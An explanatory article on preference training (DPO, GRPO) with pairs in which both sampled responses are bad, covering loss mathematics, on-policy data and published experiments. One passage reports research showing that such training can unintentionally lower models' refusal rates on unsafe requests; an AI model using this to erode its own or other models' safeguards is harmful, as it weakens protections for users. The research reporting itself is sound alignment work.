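# When both sampled responses are bad: preference training on prompts a model cannot yet handle

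## How preference pairs are made and what makes a pair both-bad

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and answers by sampling from that distribution. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on comparisons between answers (preference training). Each comparison uses a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that determines what a system does.

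Comparisons became popular because they are easy to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater who has no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. But a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is, so the label on a pair of poor answers looks the same as the label on a pair of excellent ones. This matters most on prompts beyond the policy's ability, where both responses usually fail and the label only records which failure is milder.

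### One round of training

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran the full cycle on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems with about 7,500 for training. One problem is to find how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The answer is 72. The starting policy was Llama 2 chat, with 70 billion parameters. It wrote 30 solutions to each problem, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. A script marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key. The researchers then built ten pairs per problem, with a right solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected, and updated the policy on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The updated policy then wrote 30 new solutions to each problem, and the cycle repeated.

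Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round instead of running a second, accuracy reached 74.8%, so extra data from the old policy does not account for the second round's gain.

Projects differ most in how they rank the responses. A verifier, such as an answer key or unit tests for code, can check whether some responses are right or wrong. Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so a person or a reward model ranks the responses. A reward model is a separate model that gives each response a score meant to predict human preference. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both a verifier and a reward model in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For maths, they paired a correct sample with an incorrect one.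 For prompts that real users had typed into ChatGPT, they scored the policy's samples with an open reward model, then took the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The reward model can also change during training. In one set-up in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained it again in every round on samples from the latest policy.

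### The DPO loss

Older pipelines fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which skips both steps and trains the policy directly on the pairs. DPO is now very common, and its loss shows what a policy can and cannot learn from a pair.

The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

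$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

DPO replaces the hidden score with a quantity computed from the policy itself. It rests on a ratio, which can be called $\rho$:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The top line, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, writes $y$ in answer to $x$. The bottom line is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The ratio therefore measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. For one pair the loss is

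$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big),$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs. Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ governs how tightly training ties the policy to the reference; Pang and colleagues settled on 0.1.

A gradient step on this loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The push is stronger when the policy's current ratios put the pair in the wrong order. The loss has no term for how good either response is. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$, whether both responses are excellent or both are useless.

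The underlying Bradley–Terry model has the same gap. If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. It predicts the same 73% for scores of −2 and −3, because it uses only the difference between them. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

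Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the best way to divide probability among those responses depends only on how they compare with each other. The shift is therefore harmless when every response has a score. But a single preference pair gives only the difference between two responses' scores, and if both responses are bad, nothing in the pair distinguishes a good response from anything else the policy might have written.

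Suppose a weaker policy gets the problem about Natalia and writes two solutions. The first correctly finds that she sold 24 clips in May but then adds 48 and 24 to get 62. The second takes "half as many" to mean twice as many, gets 96 for May, and arrives at a total of 144. Most judges would prefer the first solution, whose only mistake is in the final addition. DPO then pushes up the probability of that solution as strongly as if it had ended in the correct answer, 72. Experiments are needed to determine whether this helps or harms the policy.

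### Who writes the responses

The DPO loss doesn't require the policy to have generated the responses it trains on. Data is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model, an older version of the policy or a person. A lot of preference data is off-policy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the responses in one block of 125,000 pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3 came from 23 open models of very different sizes, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The first DPO recipe was offline, meaning that it trained on a fixed set of pairs collected once.

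The argument for sampling from the policy instead is that its responses contain the errors it makes now, and fresh samples after an update contain the errors that remain. Lowering the probability of another model's errors achieves little if the policy would never have made them.

In early 2024 practitioners still disagreed about how much it mattered whether the responses used for training were freshly sampled from the model being trained. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this on increasingly realistic problems. They began with a toy task whose reward they knew exactly, then gave language models artificial goals, such as writing the shortest possible response or one of average length, and finally trained a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, on a standard set of instructions. Fresher samples generally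 gave better results, and the advantage was large when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses. Freshness made hardly any difference in the average-length task, where the starting model already tended to write what the reward favoured. An on-policy version of DPO, which samples several responses, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the pairs, learned faster than offline DPO on the length tasks and produced a better policy.

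The length tasks give only limited support for on-policy sampling on hard prompts, where good responses are rare. When shorter is always better, training on any two samples of different length moves the policy in the right direction, and it can reach very short responses in small steps. A maths problem may not allow such gradual improvement.

Later work mostly supported the practical advice. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied only how often they updated the model that generated the samples to match the model in training. The starting model scored 47.4% on a test of 500 competition-style maths problems. Training raised the score to 53.7% with samples all generated beforehand, and to 58.7% with fresh samples at every step. Updating the sampling model only every 100 steps worked just as well (58.9%), so the samples do not have to come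 from the latest version of the model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests with responses judged by another model, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.4% with the fixed samples and to 62.8% with fresh ones.

There is an exception that bears on weak policies. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, gave three models one round of DPO, either on their own samples or on ready-made responses from other models, and measured the change in AlpacaEval win rate in percentage points:

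| Starting model | Win rate before training | Change with own samples | Change with other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Models that started out weaker gained less from training on their own samples. Sun and colleagues explain this by saying that a policy first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer at all, and later learns more from its own output. Zephyr's results fit this explanation. After a first round on other models' responses, a second round on its own samples added 12.5 points, while a second round on more of the ready-made data added 3.0. The pattern comes from only three models, but it is plausible, because a policy's samples can be no better than what it is able to write, so both responses will be bad on a prompt it cannot handle.

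### What counts as bad

A both-bad pair is a preference pair in which neither response meets the standard for an acceptable answer. The definition can't be applied until that standard is stated, which is easier for some tasks than for others.

The obvious standard for a maths problem is a correct final answer. By that standard, 62 and 144 are both wrong, so the pair is both-bad even if the first solution looks sensible until its last line. An answer key would never have produced this pair, because it marks both solutions wrong and so doesn't rank one above the other. For the same reason, Pang and colleagues' general procedure ignores problems for which the policy found no correct solution. (On GSM8K they avoided this by adding a human-written solution to the correct set.) Both-bad pairs get into maths data through rankers that make finer distinctions than right and wrong. For example, one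 of the reward models that Tu and colleagues used scores every step of a solution and rates the whole by its weakest step. Both clip solutions contain a false step, so an accurate model of this kind would rate both low, and which one was "chosen" might depend on a small difference in score.

The standard can also be stricter than the answer key. Pang and colleagues checked only the final answers. A solution that reaches 72 through two errors that cancel out would pass their check, but it would be bad under a standard that requires sound reasoning.

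Open-ended requests have no right answer to match, so "bad" has to mean below some threshold. The clearest published example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons from NVIDIA. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then either stated a preference or chose "Neither response is valid". They could choose "neither" only if they had rated both responses 1 or 2, where 2 describes an answer that mostly misses what the user wanted but is still usable in a small way. The guidelines reserve this option for egregious failures and ask for an ordinary preference when both answers merely leave room for improvement. In one of their examples, about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that gets the date and city right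 but the team wrong. A chosen response can therefore contain two factual errors and still be acceptable by this standard. Wang and colleagues removed a sample from the dataset if even one annotator chose "neither".

A both-bad pair is also different from a tie, because two excellent answers can tie, and one terrible answer can still be much better than another. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, records the two labels separately. The set of comparisons that *DIAL* (2026) draws on includes 814 ties and 1,494 pairs labeled "both bad". *DIAL* excludes both groups from its analysis because its model of preference allows only a winner and a loser.

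Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show what it would take to make room for "neither". They treat rejecting every response as one more option that the judge can choose, with a value $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt. The score of a response becomes $R(x,y) = \tilde{R}(x,y) - C(x)$, its raw value minus the threshold, and the response is acceptable if $R$ is above zero. With two responses on offer, the probability that the judge rejects both is

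$$P(\text{neither} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 now give a 9% chance of "neither", and scores of −2 and −3 give 84%, whereas the Bradley–Terry model treated these two pairs the same. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary because people's tolerance varies. People expect more from an answer to a factual question, but they will forgive small flaws in a short story.

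Tolerance also varies between judges and over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies votes on frozen versions of models, and interprets a vote of "both are bad" (17.0% of the total) as meaning that neither answer met that voter's own threshold. Such votes have become more common. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, the study attributes the rest of the rise to the judges. So a pair that counted as one good answer and one better answer when it was collected may count as both-bad a year or two later.

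## Why hard prompts yield two flawed samples, and what training on them does

### How often both samples fail

How likely a pair is to be both-bad depends on the policy's success rate on the prompt, written $p$, which is the probability that one sampled response is acceptable. If $p$ is 0.1, each sample fails with probability 0.9. The policy draws its two samples independently, so both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In general,

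$$P(\text{both bad}) = (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{one good}) = 2p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{both good}) = p^2.$$

The middle expression has a factor of 2 because the good response can come first or second.

| Success rate $p$ | Both bad | One good, one bad | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |

When a model's success rate on a prompt is below about 29%, both responses are bad in most pairs. At a success rate of 1%, a developer who collects one pair for each of 100 such prompts can expect about two pairs to contain an acceptable response.

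Developers often look at the average success rate over a whole set of prompts, and that average can hide most of the problem. Suppose the policy succeeds 95% of the time on half the prompts and 5% of the time on the other half. The average is 50%. If every prompt really had $p = 0.5$, a quarter of the pairs would be both-bad. In the mixed set the hard prompts give both-bad pairs 90% of the time and the easy ones almost never do, so the overall share is 45%. Pairs with one good and one bad response shrink from 50% to 9.5%. The general rule is

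$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^2\big] = (1-\bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average success rate and the variance measures how widely the prompts differ. Here the variance is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, which accounts for the jump from 25% to 45%.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found a similar split when they sampled two solutions to each GSM8K problem from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. Both solutions failed on 57.5% of the problems, and both succeeded on 22.5%. The average success rate was 32.5%. If all the problems were equally hard, that rate would make both solutions fail on 46% of them. However, the model's accuracy before training was only 25.5%, which is strangely low for a recent model, since the much older Llama 2 chat scored 55.6% on GSM8K. Some of the failures may therefore have had little to do with hard arithmetic.

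### Why later rounds don't clear them

Another round of training helps most on prompts where the policy already succeeds some of the time. Suppose it raises the success rate on the easy half of the mixed set from 95% to 99% and leaves the hard half at 5%. The average success rate rises to 52%, but the share of pairs with two bad responses stays at 45%, and the share with exactly one good response falls from 9.5% to 5.7%.

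*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a training run in which the policy wrote 16 answers to each question. Early on, nearly 45% of these groups contained no correct answer, and about 35% still contained none at the end. Any two answers from such a group make a both-bad pair, so a random pair of answers to the same question must have been both-bad at least that often. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy improves, most groups become almost entirely correct, and the few remaining errors give a sparse and unstable signal, especially on hard questions.

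The people collecting the data also move on to harder prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators for Meta's chat models wrote their own prompts, and that for the safety data Meta told them to concentrate on adversarial ones, which are designed to draw out an unsafe answer. Meta gathered new comparisons every week, using the latest models before each new round of tuning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the annotators who taught Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine began with single exchanges, went on to longer dialogues, and ended with multi-step tasks and data analysis. Meta also asked people for maths prompts that needed skills the model lacked. Using harder prompts makes sense because a prompt the policy always handles well leaves little to improve, but it also maintains the supply of prompts on which both samples fail.

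### Published counts

There is little data on how often both responses in a pair are bad, because annotators normally record only which one they prefer. The Llama 2 safety data is an older exception. Annotators had to choose one response from every pair, even if they marked it "negligibly better" or were unsure, and they also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, only the preferred response was safe.

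These figures imply that 56% of the responses were safe. If every prompt had been equally likely to draw an unsafe response, only 19% of the pairs would have been both unsafe, and about half would have contained one safe and one unsafe response. Evidently the prompts differed a great deal, and some drew unsafe responses nearly every time while others hardly ever did. Mixed pairs are also scarce partly because Meta left out any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

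Votes on Chatbot Arena cover a much wider range of requests. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses about 1.8 million of them from between May 2023 and August 2024. The monthly share of "both are bad" votes stayed between 13.8% and 20.6%. It was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, although a typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. Voters' standards rose enough to cancel out the improvement. Among pairs of models that never changed, the share was 20.4% for the weakest third and 14.5% for the strongest third. Even on easy English requests, voters chose "both are bad" 14.7% of the time.

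Chatbot Arena pairs two different models, and Meta used two variants of its own, so neither dataset shows exactly how often two samples from a single policy would both be bad. One model can succeed where the other fails, so mixing models gives no more both-bad pairs, and usually fewer, than sampling each model twice would give on average. These shares are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for training on a single policy. They are well below the share that Nie and colleagues found on maths, where responses were judged by their final answer and most were wrong.

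### What one update does

The two wrong answers to the problem about Natalia's clips, 62 and 144, can show what DPO does with a both-bad pair. Suppose the weaker policy only ever gives one of these or the correct answer, 72, and that each of the three has its own adjustable number $z$, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

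The DPO loss depends on the policy only through $\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l$, the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The softmax denominator cancels in this difference, leaving $z_w - z_l$. A gradient step therefore raises the chosen logit by $\delta$, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged. The other probabilities still change because the softmax normalizes over all the logits.

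With 62 as the chosen answer, 144 as the rejected one and a step of $\delta = 1$, the result depends heavily on where the policy starts:

| Answer | Case A, before | Case A, after | Case B, before | Case B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (correct) | 1% | 0.65% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 62 (chosen) | 50% | 87.7% | 9% | 41.8% |
| 144 (rejected) | 49% | 11.6% | 90% | 56.5% |

The pair and its label are the same in both cases. In case A the correct answer loses a third of its probability, and in case B it gains about 70%. The new probability of any good response $g$ that is not in the pair is

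$$\pi_g' = \frac{\pi_g}{1 + \pi_w\,(e^{\delta}-1) - \pi_l\,(1-e^{-\delta})}.$$

It rises only if the denominator is less than 1, so what the rejected response gives up must exceed what the chosen one takes. Since $1-e^{-\delta}$ equals $e^{-\delta}(e^{\delta}-1)$, this simplifies to

$$\pi_l > e^{\delta}\,\pi_w.$$

The good response gains probability only if the rejected response was more than $e^{\delta}$ times as likely as the chosen one, or about 2.7 times for a step of $\delta = 1$. The ratio is 10 in case B and slightly below 1 in case A. A both-bad pair therefore helps when it suppresses a very common failure in favour of a rare one. When the milder failure is already the policy's usual response, training on the pair makes that failure more likely and everything else less likely.

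Even in case B the benefit is temporary, because $\delta$ accumulates as training continues on the same pair. The probability of 72 peaks at a total shift of about 1.15, when 62 and 144 are equally likely, and is back to 1% at a shift of 2.3. Nothing in DPO's objective stops the shift at the peak. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a step raises a response's probability whenever the response wins comparisons more often than the policy's current ratios imply. Suppose judges prefer 62 to 144 in 73% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratios imply 73% only once the shift reaches 5, and by then the probability of 72 has fallen to 0.07%.

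The policy occasionally samples the correct answer, 72, and DPO then makes it more likely. In case A this happens in about 2% of pairs, which is just enough to raise 72 slightly overall if the steps are small and average over many fresh pairs. If the policy instead starts with 62 at 80% and 144 at 19%, about 30% of pairs train it to prefer 62 to 144, while still only 2% pair 72 with a wrong answer, so 72 becomes less likely on average.

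### What the three-answer policy leaves out

A real language model uses the same parameters to produce every response, rather than a separate logit for each. An update on one pair therefore also changes the probabilities of unsampled responses to that prompt and of responses to other prompts.

The model also spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts. Any particular 100-word solution is extremely unlikely, so moving probability from one exact text to another would hardly affect the rest. The percentages above make sense only for kinds of response, such as all the solutions that reach 62 through the same mistake, and only if the probabilities of the responses within each kind rise and fall together.

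Training moves the probabilities of responses with similar meanings together to some extent. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single preference pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response close in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the training data, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed.

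This could favour both-bad pairs. The solution that ends in 62 matches a correct solution until the final addition, so training towards it might also make the correct solution more likely. The policy might also learn to read "half as many" correctly and apply this to an easier problem where it can do the sum. But it might equally learn to get final additions wrong. The three-answer policy cannot show which effect is larger, because it treats 62 and 144 as equally unrelated to 72.

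### When the chosen response loses probability too

The chosen response always gains probability in the three-answer policy, but in real models it often becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses widens, so it can fall while both lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the pair doesn't determine which ones.

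Razin and colleagues produced the effect in a very simple setting. They trained small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement and each response was a single token (a word or piece of a word). When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

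This happens because training on a pair pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected token's vector. The model gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors align with that state. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what makes both negative. The remaining direction can align better with an unrelated token, or one with the opposite meaning, than with "No".

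Similar responses should therefore make displacement worse, and Razin and colleagues found that they do, if similarity means similarity inside the model. For longer responses they add up the internal vectors that the model produces along the text. Calling this sum $h(y)$, their score is

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle h(y_w), h(y_l) \rangle - \lVert h(y_w) \rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The name stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". The researchers ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by this score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses gained. Counting how many edits would turn one text into the other did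 not predict displacement, so two responses can look quite different on the page and still cause it.

Razin and colleagues' safety experiment is their most relevant to both-bad pairs. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and labelled a refusal as better than an answer that complied. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so most of the drop could have come from both-good pairs. The researchers therefore also trained on each type of pair separately. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied, which are both-bad by this standard, also lowered the refusal rates, even though those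 pairs contained no refusals.

This is good evidence that both-bad pairs can do harm, but it comes from small models and one unusual task, where each response either is or isn't a refusal and the two types are near opposites. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that displacement is often harmless there. In their experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that rewards the policy for reproducing the chosen response also worked, but less well.

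Displacement also occurs outside the training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that chosen and rejected responses in test data both become much less likely after DPO.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the effect to interference between pairs. In their tests, the chosen response became more likely when they trained on one pair, but many chosen responses became less likely when they trained on a whole dataset. Razin and colleagues show that training on a single prompt can be enough to cause the effect. The two findings may not conflict, because Kim and colleagues took only one training step, while Razin and colleagues report the largest fall at any point in training.

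### Groups with no correct answer

Reinforcement learning with a verifier treats the same failures very differently. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt, often 4 to 16, and gives each a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then computes an advantage for each response,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

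where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the policy.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of $G$ answers are correct. For a group of eight, this is 0.5 when half the answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none is.

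A forced choice produces a training signal even when both responses are wrong. Suppose a model has a 1% success rate on each of 100 prompts, and we sample two responses to each. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards would ignore about 98 of the pairs and learn from the other two, which would almost certainly each contrast a correct answer with a wrong one. DPO with a judge who must always choose would learn from all 100 pairs, and about 98 of its updates would favor one wrong answer over another.

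Ignoring failures can also cause problems. GRPO often includes a penalty, the KL term, for drifting from the reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that when all the rewards in a group are the same, only this penalty acts, even if every response is unsafe. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty can come to dominate on hard problems, and the model then gets worse.

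A lot of sampling also goes to waste. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four answers from one GRPO run on GSM8K. All four answers were wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in 14.5%, so more than two-thirds of the groups gave the policy no learning signal. Over seven runs, average accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% after 200 steps. With groups of eight, which are less often all right or all wrong, the same method reached 81.7%.

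Nie and colleagues then replaced the group average with a fixed standard that gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1. An all-wrong group now pushes down all of its answers. In the three-answer policy, lowering the logits of 62 and 144 by 1 each would raise the correct answer from 1% to 2.7% in both case A and case B. With groups of four, this change brought accuracy to 73.8% on average, although individual runs ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%. Some of that gain may have come from all-correct groups, which also provide a training signal under the fixed standard. With groups of eight, the advantage over ordinary GRPO was much smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%.

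The zero signal also depends on rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a judge gives graded scores instead, GRPO can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose four answers are all wrong and score −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the answer with −1 is above average and GRPO makes it more likely, just as DPO would if a judge had picked it as the better of two. Garg and colleagues expect this to be common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most answers fail and the average is low.

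## The view that the less bad response still teaches something

Garg and colleagues treat it as a flaw when training makes the least bad of several wrong answers more likely. The opposing view is that comparing two bad responses is useful as long as the chosen one is better. The policy learns from the difference between them, which can move it towards answers better than either.

A policy slightly more realistic than the three-answer one shows how this could work. Suppose the problem about Natalia takes two skills, reading "half as many" correctly and adding correctly, and the policy succeeds or fails at each independently. It reads correctly 20% of the time and adds correctly 50% of the time, so it reaches 72 in 10% of its attempts. Let $\phi(y)$ list what a solution gets right, with a 1 or a 0 for each skill. If each skill has one adjustable number behind it, a DPO step moves those numbers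 along

$$\nabla\big[\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)\big] = \phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l),$$

and anything the two solutions have in common cancels out.

The solution that ends in 62 reads the phrase correctly but adds wrongly, and the one that ends in 134 gets both wrong. If the first is chosen and the second rejected, the difference is (1, 0). A step of size 1 raises correct reading from 20% to 40% and leaves correct addition at 50%, so the success rate doubles to 20%, even though both solutions were wrong. If the rejected solution is instead the one that ends in 144, which misreads the phrase but adds correctly, the difference is (1, −1). The same step then also cuts correct addition from 50% to 27%, and the success rate rises only from 10% to 11%. The best pairs of bad responses are therefore those in which the chosen response is better in some respect and no worse in the others.

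The argument matters most for prompts where the policy almost never succeeds. Right-or-wrong rewards give no signal when every sample fails, but a judge may still be able to tell which failure is closer to a correct response.

### Training on wrong answers only

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of this idea in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, where they trained a model on pairs in which both answers were wrong. They needed tasks where some wrong answers are worse than others, and they used four. In the first, the model looked for the shortest path through a network. If the best path has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. In the second, Knowledge Crosswords, the model filled three blanks with names from a list of options and was scored on how many it got right. In the third, it wrote biographies and was scored on the share of facts that Wikipedia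 supports. The fourth used commonsense questions, and a separate model rated how plausible each option was.

Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers to every question. Yao and colleagues threw out the correct ones, paired up the rest, and asked a judge model which answer in each pair was less wrong. The judges never saw the answer key. (With a key, a developer could also rank wrong solutions by how likely each makes the right answer, but Yao and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that have none.)

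Across all the methods, the judges picked the less wrong answer in 55.3% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. When comparing two answers directly, Llama 3 8B did no better than guessing (49.6%). GPT-4o was right in 56.2% of pairs, or 62.4% after the researchers dropped verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. The best method reached 70.9% by having GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and keeping only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps. When GPT-4o scored its own answers, accuracy fell by about 21%, and it chose correctly only 40% of the time on Knowledge Crosswords.

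Errors like these weaken the training signal, because a wrong label cancels a right one. DPO weights every pair equally at the start of training, so if a judge is right with probability $q$ and its mistakes are random, the average push towards the less wrong answer is $2q-1$ times what perfect labels would give. This factor is 0.42 for the best method and 0.11 for the average one.

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. These are its accuracies when every answer in the pairs was its own:

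| Task | Before training | Wrong answers only, GPT-4o scores with the largest gaps | Wrong answers only, ranked by the measure of wrongness | Right answers over wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 58.4% | 57.6% | 80.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 29.2% | 18.2% | 15.3% |

On the shortest-path task, accuracy doubled even though the training data contained no correct path. The remaining wrong paths also came closer to the best length. Across all four tasks and all methods of pairing wrong answers, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points.

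On Knowledge Crosswords, training the policy to prefer right answers over wrong ones raised accuracy to 80.5%, while no run trained only on wrong answers got past 62.7%. But the policy was already right more than half the time on this task, so it had plenty of correct answers to learn from.

By contrast, the shortest-path results are the best evidence for keeping both-bad pairs on hard prompts. Pairs of a right and a wrong path barely helped, probably because a policy with a 14% success rate finds correct paths mainly in the easier networks, so those pairs contain little information about the hard ones. This explanation fits what happened when Yao and colleagues added answers from the two GPT models. Right-over-wrong pairs then reached 26.8%, close to the 30.3% from the best wrong-only pairs.

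This result has several limitations. Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions. The judge was GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the policy, so the policy did not improve unaided. Shortest path is also an unusually favourable task because a shorter path is always closer to the answer, much as in Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks. A policy that learns to look for shorter paths will sometimes find the shortest. The equivalent for a proof or a program is less obvious. On two related tasks that were not in the training data, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.2 points, although the wrong answers became less wrong.

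Surprisingly, Yao and colleagues found no significant correlation between the accuracy of the labels and the gain in correct answers. On the shortest-path task, ranking by actual path length gave 18.2%, well below the 29.2% from GPT-4o's error-prone scores. If models learn from the direction of the difference, accurate labels should help most. One explanation is that GPT-4o's pairs came from the largest score gaps, and that a few clear contrasts help more than many faint ones. Another is that GPT-4o favored some quality besides being less wrong, such as more orderly working, and that this quality helped.

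### Weak responses and a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the first explanation. It focuses on the size of the quality gap, or "delta", between the two responses. The hypothesis concerns pairs whose chosen response is no better than what the policy can already write. Fine-tuning on that response alone should do nothing or make the policy worse, but preference training on the pair should still improve the policy and take it beyond the level of the chosen response.

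Their simplest experiment defines quality as the number of section headings in bold type. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them per response on average. The researchers trained it on responses with two or three:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
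| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81, far more than in any response in the data. The last two rows rule out the explanation that DPO adds headings regardless of what the pairs contain.

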